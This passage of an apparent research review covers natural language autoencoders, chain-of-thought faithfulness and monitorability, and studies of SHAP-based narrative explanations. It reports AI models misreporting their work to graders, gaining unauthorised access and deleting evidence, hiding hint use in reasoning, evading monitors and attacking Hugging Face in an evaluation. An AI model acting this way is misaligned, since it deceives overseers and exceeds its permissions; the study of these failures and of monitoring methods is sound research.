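Full-sized NLAs show little sign of these codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï found that rewriting a description harmed reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing it with a description of another activation. Codes may develop more easily in the toy stories, which used a small, fixed vocabulary. Still, those experiments show that codes can develop under the standard reward.

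Dingeto tried to repair the verbalizer by rewarding it for claims on which the reconstruction depended. It learned to rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward, but his audit of individual claims showed no improvement. He therefore proposes changing the target model instead, with a method called RECAP. Small linear readers train alongside the target model and have to recover chosen facts from its activations. The combined loss is

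(error in predicting text) + *w* × (error in reading the chosen facts)

where *w* sets how much the second part matters. In the toy stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of the words that the verbalizer reported as present in the text really were there, compared with 6% without RECAP. The estimated cost in ordinary language prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

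A new linear reader that Dingeto fitted after training provided the more reliable check. It ranked a random true claim above a random false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. He then simulated an adversary who replaced true words in the description with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. Choosing words this way avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would cause, but the linear reader still ranked the true words above the false ones 95% of the time.

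RECAP covers only facts that developers choose in advance, and it has to be part of the target model's training. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the readers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. A model can also store a fact without using it, and changing the relevant activations had almost no effect on behaviour. So RECAP may help an auditor check whether an activation contains a named fact, but not whether that fact explains the model's answer.

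### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's objection centres on this gap between containing and using information. They argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. They point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion experiment tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't present reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. They warn that the verbalizer, which is a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular phrase. They advise looking for recurring themes and confirming hypotheses by other methods. Šekrst and Geld consider this advice sound for ordinary faults, such as the language switching, but researchers may have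 no other way to confirm a suspicion of strategic deception.

They also worry that people will misunderstand the results. Anthropic announced the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and news coverage repeated the idea. A regulator who takes this literally might treat a description as testimony, or assume that nothing is wrong because no description looks suspicious.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the parts of a description that identify a state separately from those that explain its role. Researchers would treat the explanatory parts as hypotheses and test at least a sample of them by intervention. They could edit an explanatory phrase and rebuild the activation, as in the rhyme experiment. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score provides no support for the phrase. If it does, they can apply the difference to the target model and see whether its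 behaviour changes as the phrase predicts.

### Newer versions and safety audits

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, address some of these faults. Mossing also worked on the original NLA. In a short final phase of training, they used a language model as a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This substantially improved accuracy on claims checkable against the text, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward doesn't cover claims about the network's reasoning, because the judge has nothing to check them against.

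Their tests provide some of the best evidence that an NLA can reveal information a model doesn't report. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 wordings, Qwen was more accurate from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The descriptions apparently contained information that Qwen used to predict text but couldn't report when asked. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone.

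Bazzani and Mossing had less success identifying causes. One test asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which requires knowing what the model would have answered without the hint. Performance stopped improving after 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened under other conditions. Some other abilities, including describing the technique behind a mathematical answer, declined with longer training even as reconstruction improved.

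An NLA may also help compare two versions of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models.

Anthropic already uses NLAs when it examines new models before release. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a task the model had to complete without macros, which are small automated routines. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. Anthropic also applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.8 while it was still training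 that model. Some of the descriptions suggested that Opus was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned one.

Bazzani and Mossing also report that an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain access rights it shouldn't have had, and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. An investigator can read the record of the model's actions to confirm that it removed the evidence. The NLA's description adds a claim about why, which is the kind of claim that Šekrst and Geld want researchers to test by intervention.

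## Does a model's own account of its reasoning show how it decided?

Language models can also describe their own decisions. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought. They can also explain an answer afterwards if a user asks.

It matters whether a language model explains its reasoning before or after it answers, because it writes one token at a time and takes everything written so far as input. If a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and first writes "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68", it then only has to add 340 and 68 to get 408. The chain of thought is then part of the computation, whereas an explanation written after the answer can't have contributed to it.

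A chain of thought may or may not contribute to a model's answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting Claude models' chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the model probably didn't depend on the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found this dependence varied substantially between tasks.

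Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought (CoT) as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using CoT also treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Planting a hint

One way to test a chain of thought is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by adding an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These additions influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out a simple picture in which the question determines the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone determines the answer. If that were true, a suggestion that left no trace in the text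 couldn't have changed the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger version in 2025, with models trained to write long chains of thought:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and picks, say, option C.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that points to another option, say A.
3. If the answer changes to A, the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint and relies on it.

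The researchers used six kinds of hint. In one, the user suggested an answer. Another showed computer code that seemed to come from the grading program and contained the answer. A third put a black square next to the right option in ten example questions and next to the hinted option in the real one.

Some answers change by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. If 30 answers move to the hinted option and 5 move to each of the two remaining options, about 5 of the 30 probably moved by chance.

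Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In most cases, then, a reader would have seen reasons that left out the hint. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

These two figures don't hold for all models. Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The share of hints that the models acknowledged, among those that influenced their answers, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training and family mattered more than its size. The models had the lowest acknowledgment rate, 35.5%, for hints that presented the answer as one they had already given.

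Young also searched the texts for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, but only 28.6% of the answers to the user. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The answers may also just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't find out about the hint.

The results also depend on which language model judges the texts. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, repeated the test on thirty models and couldn't reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its chains of thought seemed much more faithful. Part of the difference may come from the choice of judge. Claude 3 Opus's ratings were close to the original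 figure, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts as considerably more faithful. Nobody has a set of correct verdicts to check the two judges against.

All thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap came from the design of the test. A right hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong the first time, and models often get such questions right on a second try without the hint, so they have no influence to report. When the researchers removed these questions, the median gap fell to 19 points.

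The newest GPT models in the study often followed wrong hints but rarely acknowledged them. However, their developer shows outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought, so the full text may have mentioned hints that the summary left out.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two opposite questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and the model may have constructed it to fit an answer it was already going to give. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

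### How a model adds 36 and 59

In hint experiments, a model's account of its reasoning leaves something out. Lindsey and colleagues found an explanation that described a different method from the one the model had used. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

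The attribution graph for this sum showed two parallel routes. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, 5, using the feature for 6 plus 9 that the researchers had at first mislabelled. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The graph contained no step that carried a 1.

The evidence for this is better than for most graphs, because researchers can check arithmetic features exhaustively. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, so it can reproduce that explanation however its own layers compute the sum.

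The prediction test would probably not show that this explanation is wrong. An observer who believed that the model carried the 1 would expect it to answer 95 and to get other easy sums right. The two methods would give different answers only where the model makes mistakes, since a poor estimate of the total could put an answer off by ten while leaving its last digit correct.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

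Even so, people may want an explanation mainly to predict what a model will do next, and the evidence is more favourable for this purpose. In February 2026 Mayne and colleagues applied the prediction test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most cases came from data sets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who leave their jobs.

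Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The best explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that observers would otherwise have got wrong. The conclusion was the same when observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

Explanations borrowed from a different model helped almost as much. The table shows the normalized gain for the top three models in each family.

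| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The Gemma models can't get this knowledge by rereading a chain of thought, because they don't write one. But the outsider's explanation provides about nine tenths of the benefit in every model family. A competent model can therefore work out most of what helps observers from the question and the answer, without access to the process that produced the answer.

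Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

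Moral dilemmas like this one produced the lowest average gain, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. On income predictions, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures reflect the difficulty of putting the relevant criteria into words, not an attempt to hide social bias. They also note that the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that it is unknown how the results would carry over to situations where they do.

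### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that someone monitoring an AI system for dangerous plans may not need an account of every influence on every answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, but it would probably need the scratchpad for a complicated plan, which should then leave traces there.

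To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and paired them with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. If a model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue. One hard clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the correct solution a probability of 1% or less when it had to solve the clue without writing anything first. The three hints METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that every model could use them immediately.

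METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B with clues that required written reasoning. The model plausibly left out both its reasoning and any mention of the clue in only three runs, and METR may have misclassified those.

This result uses a looser standard than the hint experiments did. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. It has shown every step of the calculation but given a false source, and METR counts that as faithful under the looser standard. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

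METR then had another language model read the chains of thought and decide whether the model had used a clue or solved the problem. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without one. The model often didn't mention the easiest clues in its chain of thought, but the detector still identified about 99% of the runs with them, presumably because the text didn't look like a real solution.

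The false alarms would matter more in everyday use. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, a detector with these error rates would catch 993 of the 1,000 bad runs in a million, but it would also flag about 38,000 harmless ones. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which could have made them mention the clues more often. It reports that the results held up under modest attempts to make the models obscure their reasoning.

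Investigators have already relied on models' chains of thought. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*).

### Training that changes the text

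Training could make chains of thought less useful to a monitor, most obviously if developers reward or punish models for what they write there. Suppose a grader lowers the score whenever a model writes that it will cheat. The model can raise its score by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls such grading "one of the clearest risks to monitorability", because models may learn to produce misleading reasoning. Critch and Krueger raise a similar objection to rewarding explanations that convince people.

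OpenAI therefore tries to keep the chain of thought away from the graders that score its models in training, but found that some graders had accidentally been given it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

A model's written reasoning may not be informative even if graders never see it. Chen and colleagues rewarded models only for their answers, in settings where a hint led to the reward, and the models learned to use the hints. According to Young, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. The training neither punished nor rewarded them for mentioning the hints.

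### Reasoning that is never written down

A model's design can also move reasoning out of the text. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once and writes a new token before the next pass begins, so a long calculation has to go through the written text at many points. A looped model sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Each extra pass can do another step of the calculation without putting it into text.

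Developers are interested in this design because it saves money. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He also describes a dispute that began when The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in part of GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the loops so the reasoning stayed legible.

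Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the design.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability here is the ability of a monitor to tell what a model did, and in particular whether it misbehaved. In OpenAI's tests, a second language model sees Astra's chain of thought, or its actions and answers, or both, and then answers a question about Astra's behaviour. The score combines two rates:

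score = (share of positive cases the monitor identifies) × (share of negative cases it clears)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra writes less and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra's chains of thought were long, but it remained in two groups of tests. In one group, on health questions, information that the testers added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that information. Turpin and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023. However, Astra's final answers on the health questions cited the added information more often than Sol's did, so a monitor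 that read only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. That weakens METR's argument, which applies only to tasks too hard to do without written reasoning.

Astra is better at following instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, the prompt asked a trivia question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra gave the right answer, but its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and showed nothing about how it found the answer.

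These results overturn some reassuring earlier findings from OpenAI. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Another OpenAI post was titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but in Astra, control over the chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning.

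OpenAI doesn't yet know what caused the increase in control. From its own assessment of its training, it is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, and quite confident that the new design did not cause the increase. Control increased along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right, a chain of thought can become less informative even when developers avoid both dangers critics had warned about.

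The system card also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, mainly when testers told it to. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so METR's argument may still hold for the hardest tasks. Monitors were much better at detecting sabotage when they saw Astra's actions as well as its chain of thought. Actions reveal less when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the result can look just like an unintentional failure.

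OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. It says that if the trend continues in future models, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct. It has promised not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but the system card doesn't state the limit. OpenAI is investigating one alternative, monitoring activations directly, which would not depend on what a model writes.

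## Do explanations in words and pictures help people judge AI decisions?

An explanation can help a person understand a model, change how much they trust it, or improve the decisions they make with it. A loan officer who has read the lender's points table may be able to calculate any applicant's score but still not notice when a score is misleading.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that nobody can measure interpretability directly. They therefore varied how many input variables a model used and whether participants could see its workings. They measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it and whether they noticed its mistakes. Participants found simple models with visible workings easier to predict, but seeing the workings did not help them notice mistakes.

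The officer can predict the lender's score just by adding up points, but seeing that the score is wrong for an applicant takes information that isn't in the table or available to the model, such as that the "missed payment" was the bank's mistake.

### Following wrong advice

Some early studies found that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that this happened only when the AI alone was more accurate than the person alone or the person and AI together. Anything that makes people follow the AI more often will then raise their accuracy, even if it teaches them nothing.

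Bansal and colleagues tested people on three data sets, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People who had the AI's advice did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic shows why this doesn't help:

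accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

Here *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* is how often the person follows right advice, and *w* is how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and a loan officer follows 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. The officer's accuracy is 0.63 (right advice followed) + 0.12 (wrong advice rejected), or 75%. If explanations raise the two rates to 93% and 67%, the officer follows the AI more often but is still right 75% of the time. An officer who always followed it would be right only 70% of the time. The most useful explanation would lower *w* by making wrong advice look doubtful.

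### Text or heat maps for clinicians

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser and colleagues gave clinicians AI advice with a written explanation, a heat map or both. The written explanations led clinicians to rely on the AI too much, and adding a heat map reduced the problem.

One possible reason is that a sentence can state a finding, while a heat map only directs the clinician to a place in the image that they still have to examine themselves. The result doesn't show that heat maps are more faithful. In the comparisons with radiologists' outlines, the strongest point of the heat map often fell outside the outlined area.

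AI decisions based on tables of data are usually explained with either a chart of SHAP scores, which divide a model's output among its input variables, or a written account of those scores. Most people prefer the written account. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP scores into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. The figure was 90% for statements about what would have changed the decision.

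The narratives also tended to greatly improve people's performance on an objective test of how well they understood the model. But they did not affect whether people's own decisions agreed with the AI's.

### From scores to sentences

To produce a narrative of this kind, SHAP translates the model's behaviour into scores, and a language model then translates the scores into prose. Even if the scores are right, the language model can change them in translation.

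Take the applicant who missed a payment, earns €2,300 a month and has had her account for six years. Her SHAP scores were −21 for the missed payment, +10 for income and +6 for the account. Suppose a language model receives these numbers and writes: "Your income of €2,600 mattered most and helped your application. The payment you missed counted against you, and so did the age of your account." This text contains three kinds of error:

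- **Value:** her income is €2,300.
- **Rank:** the missed payment mattered most, since 21 is larger than 10.
- **Sign:** the age of her account helped her.

The wrong sign may do the most harm, because she might wait for her account to age before reapplying, even though its age already earns her the maximum points.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, check for these errors automatically. A language model reads the narrative and writes down the rank, sign and value it gives for each variable. A simple program then compares this list with the original SHAP table. For *M* narratives with *n* variables each, the score for rank, sign or value is

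accuracy = (number of entries that match the table or that the narrative doesn't state) / (*M* × *n*)

The faulty text above scores 1/3 for rank, because swapping two variables puts both in the wrong place. It scores 2/3 for sign and 2/3 for value, since leaving out the exact age of the account doesn't count as an error.

He and Martens tested 100 narratives from five data sets on subjects such as credit, diabetes and exam results. Each narrative gave the rank, sign and value of the four most important variables. Accuracy averaged 90.0% for rank, 95.8% for sign and 99.0% for value, but 31 of the narratives contained at least one error. Each narrative had twelve entries, so even a low error rate per entry left many narratives with an error. He and Martens picked the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement, so 31% probably overstates the usual rate for that language model.

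Some errors happened because the language model relied on common sense instead of the scores. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage.

This tendency is worrying because surprising effects are often the ones people most need to see. In the pneumonia model described earlier, doctors spotted a dangerous pattern because the asthma curve pointed the wrong way. A language model that "corrected" the sign in its narrative would have hidden the problem.

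### Correcting the prose

He and Martens also tried sending the errors back to the language model for revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two revisions reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 3. (The automatic check had counted 30 at the start this time, because it doesn't always read the same text in the same way.)

With another agent added to ask for smoother prose, 25 or 28 narratives were still faulty at the end, depending on the version. Making a narrative read better made it harder to keep faithful, because this agent might ask for similar variables to appear together, which changed their order of importance, or for an effect to be reversed so that it made more sense.

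The check itself makes mistakes. If a narrative calls one effect "slight" and another "minor", it is unclear which is larger, so the check may report an error where a human reader would see none. He and Martens had five language models vote on what each narrative meant, which improved the results for four of the five models they tested.

The check has two larger gaps. It assumes that the SHAP scores describe the model correctly, and it covers only rank, sign and value. The narratives also contain reasons that are not in the scores. One narrative about a football match lists the team's 22 fouls as a negative factor and adds that they probably reflect a lack of discipline. The SHAP table contains the fouls and their score, but nothing about discipline. Because the check does not cover such reasons, a narrative could pass every check even if the language model made all of them up.

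### Who gets the wrong reasons?

Errors in these narratives can affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, generated narratives for 400 people with unfavourable predictions, 100 from each of four data sets. The imagined consequences were a refused loan, a missed promotion, compulsory extra classes and rejection from law school. The predictive models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age or race.

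Five language models wrote the narratives, each covering the three most important variables. The table shows how often they were right.

| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

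In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a variable in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. The two small models did this with more than half of all favourable variables, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods".

For a third of the students, a language model had to explain a bad outcome even though all three variables suggested a good one. This happened partly because the models flagged anyone whose predicted risk of failure was at least 10%. Some narratives then included a made-up weakness. Students who had never failed a class read that their record showed they had "faced challenges in the past".

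To find out why groups received different narratives, the researchers wrote three versions of each prompt. One included the person's sex, age or other protected attribute, one left it out, and one changed it to another value. If changing the attribute changes the narrative, the language model is responding to the attribute; otherwise, the difference between groups must come from the rest of the profile.

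In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. More women (53%) than men (26%) had one to five years of experience, so the narratives gave the right sign for the most important variable for 37% of women and 70% of men. The same error affected younger employees more than older ones, and relabelling the younger employees as older hardly changed the accuracy of their narratives. Hiding people's sex or age from the language model would therefore not have solved the problem.

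The two most accurate models showed no significant differences of this kind, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated groups differently in another way. For 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants in the law school data, it added a statement that gender and race had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their rate fell to 10%.

The statement was true, but it took up space in a text limited to 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the variables outside the main three when the language model was given their race, and 28.0% when it wasn't. These applicants received less information about their own applications because part of the text was used to assure them that they had been treated fairly.

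Van den Bulck and colleagues conclude that developers need both a more accurate language model and prompts without protected attributes. No applicants read the narratives, so the study doesn't show whether the differences would change what people understand or do.

### A high score for making sense

In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model explains each prediction in prose. It receives the SHAP scores, the patient's notes, a medical dictionary of related conditions and a list of clinical thresholds.

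The prose scored 0.793 out of 1 for "sensemaking", compared with 0.270 for the SHAP scores written out as text. It also scored higher for usefulness and medical plausibility, but the two scored almost the same for faithfulness, at 0.761 and 0.753.

Another language model gave all of these ratings, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to ask clinicians next. The prose also drew on notes and medical knowledge that the SHAP scores didn't include, so the comparison isn't only between prose and numbers. A plain list of the same facts might have scored well too.

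The system's instructions forbade unsupported claims, but the language model sometimes made them. In some runs with a small model, the text wrongly described a patient as receiving two heart drugs, dobutamine and dopamine. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend using the prose alongside the SHAP scores, not in place of them.

### Do narratives improve decisions?

Marusich and colleagues tested people's decisions directly, using 320 participants recruited through Prolific, a website for research studies. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether a student would pass a class. Each participant made six practice decisions and then 20 more. They saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and learned after each decision whether they had been correct.

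One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation from GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, without SHAP scores, so the experiment tests how narrative prose affects decisions but not how errors in translating scores affect them.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected the more persuasive explanations to lower it. The type of explanation accounted for only about 1% of the variation. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. They showed a similar but weaker tendency with the persuasive style and no notable one with the extreme style, perhaps because they found it unconvincing.

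Further analysis suggested that people with explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and that the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. People were better at telling the two apart when they saw only the prediction. This matches the pattern Bansal and colleagues found, although Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

Narratives could still affect accuracy despite this result. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both right and wrong advice 5 points more often, their accuracy should rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small gain. But the gain would come from following the AI more often, which people could do without an explanation.

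The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation. The share was 23% to 24% with the two persuasive styles, but this difference could be due to chance.

### A test with language models as readers

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives based on SHAP scores, using language models in place of people. A forecasting model predicted a household's electricity use for 60 different weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives of its SHAP scores, then judged the forecasts with and without the narratives, and could see the scores in both cases.

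| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from false data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

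Only the last difference was statistically significant. For that task, the researchers changed the household's past electricity use to be too low in the cold season and too high in the warm one. The model made forecasts from these false figures, SHAP scored each input's contribution, and the narratives described the scores. The language models that wrote the narratives could have flagged that the figures didn't suit the season, but they described the figures as normal.

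The narratives may have been faithful to the model and still misleading, because the model had relied on those figures. They also made the judges more trusting in general, raising the share of forecasts they called reliable from 95% to 98% for ordinary data and from 70% to 85% for false data. Judged on the ordinary data alone, the narratives would have seemed slightly helpful.

In the second experiment, some judges received a narrative about the wrong week. They were right 45.8% of the time, and their confidence averaged 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for those with the correct narrative and 3.81 for those with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the increase with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance, and in the first experiment the narrative did not significantly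 raise confidence beyond the increase from the SHAP scores and accuracy figures.

The results on the other tasks don't rule out a real benefit either. After the worked examples, the odds of a correct answer with narratives could have been anywhere from 25% lower to more than four times higher. Lukassen and colleagues also warn that language models are imperfect substitutes for people.

That difference may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Martens and colleagues, whose narratives helped people understand a model. A narrative that repeats a list of SHAP scores adds little for a language model, which can read the list without much difficulty, but someone who has never seen a SHAP chart may learn a lot from it. Even after understanding the scores, that person still wouldn't know whether the prediction was right.

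### Task, time and expertise

Other experiments have had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues mention one in which explanations helped visitors to an art festival decide which mushrooms to pick. They also cite a meta-analysis that found explanations often provide no benefit beyond the AI's prediction. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which people did worse with SHAP or LIME explanations than with the raw data alone.

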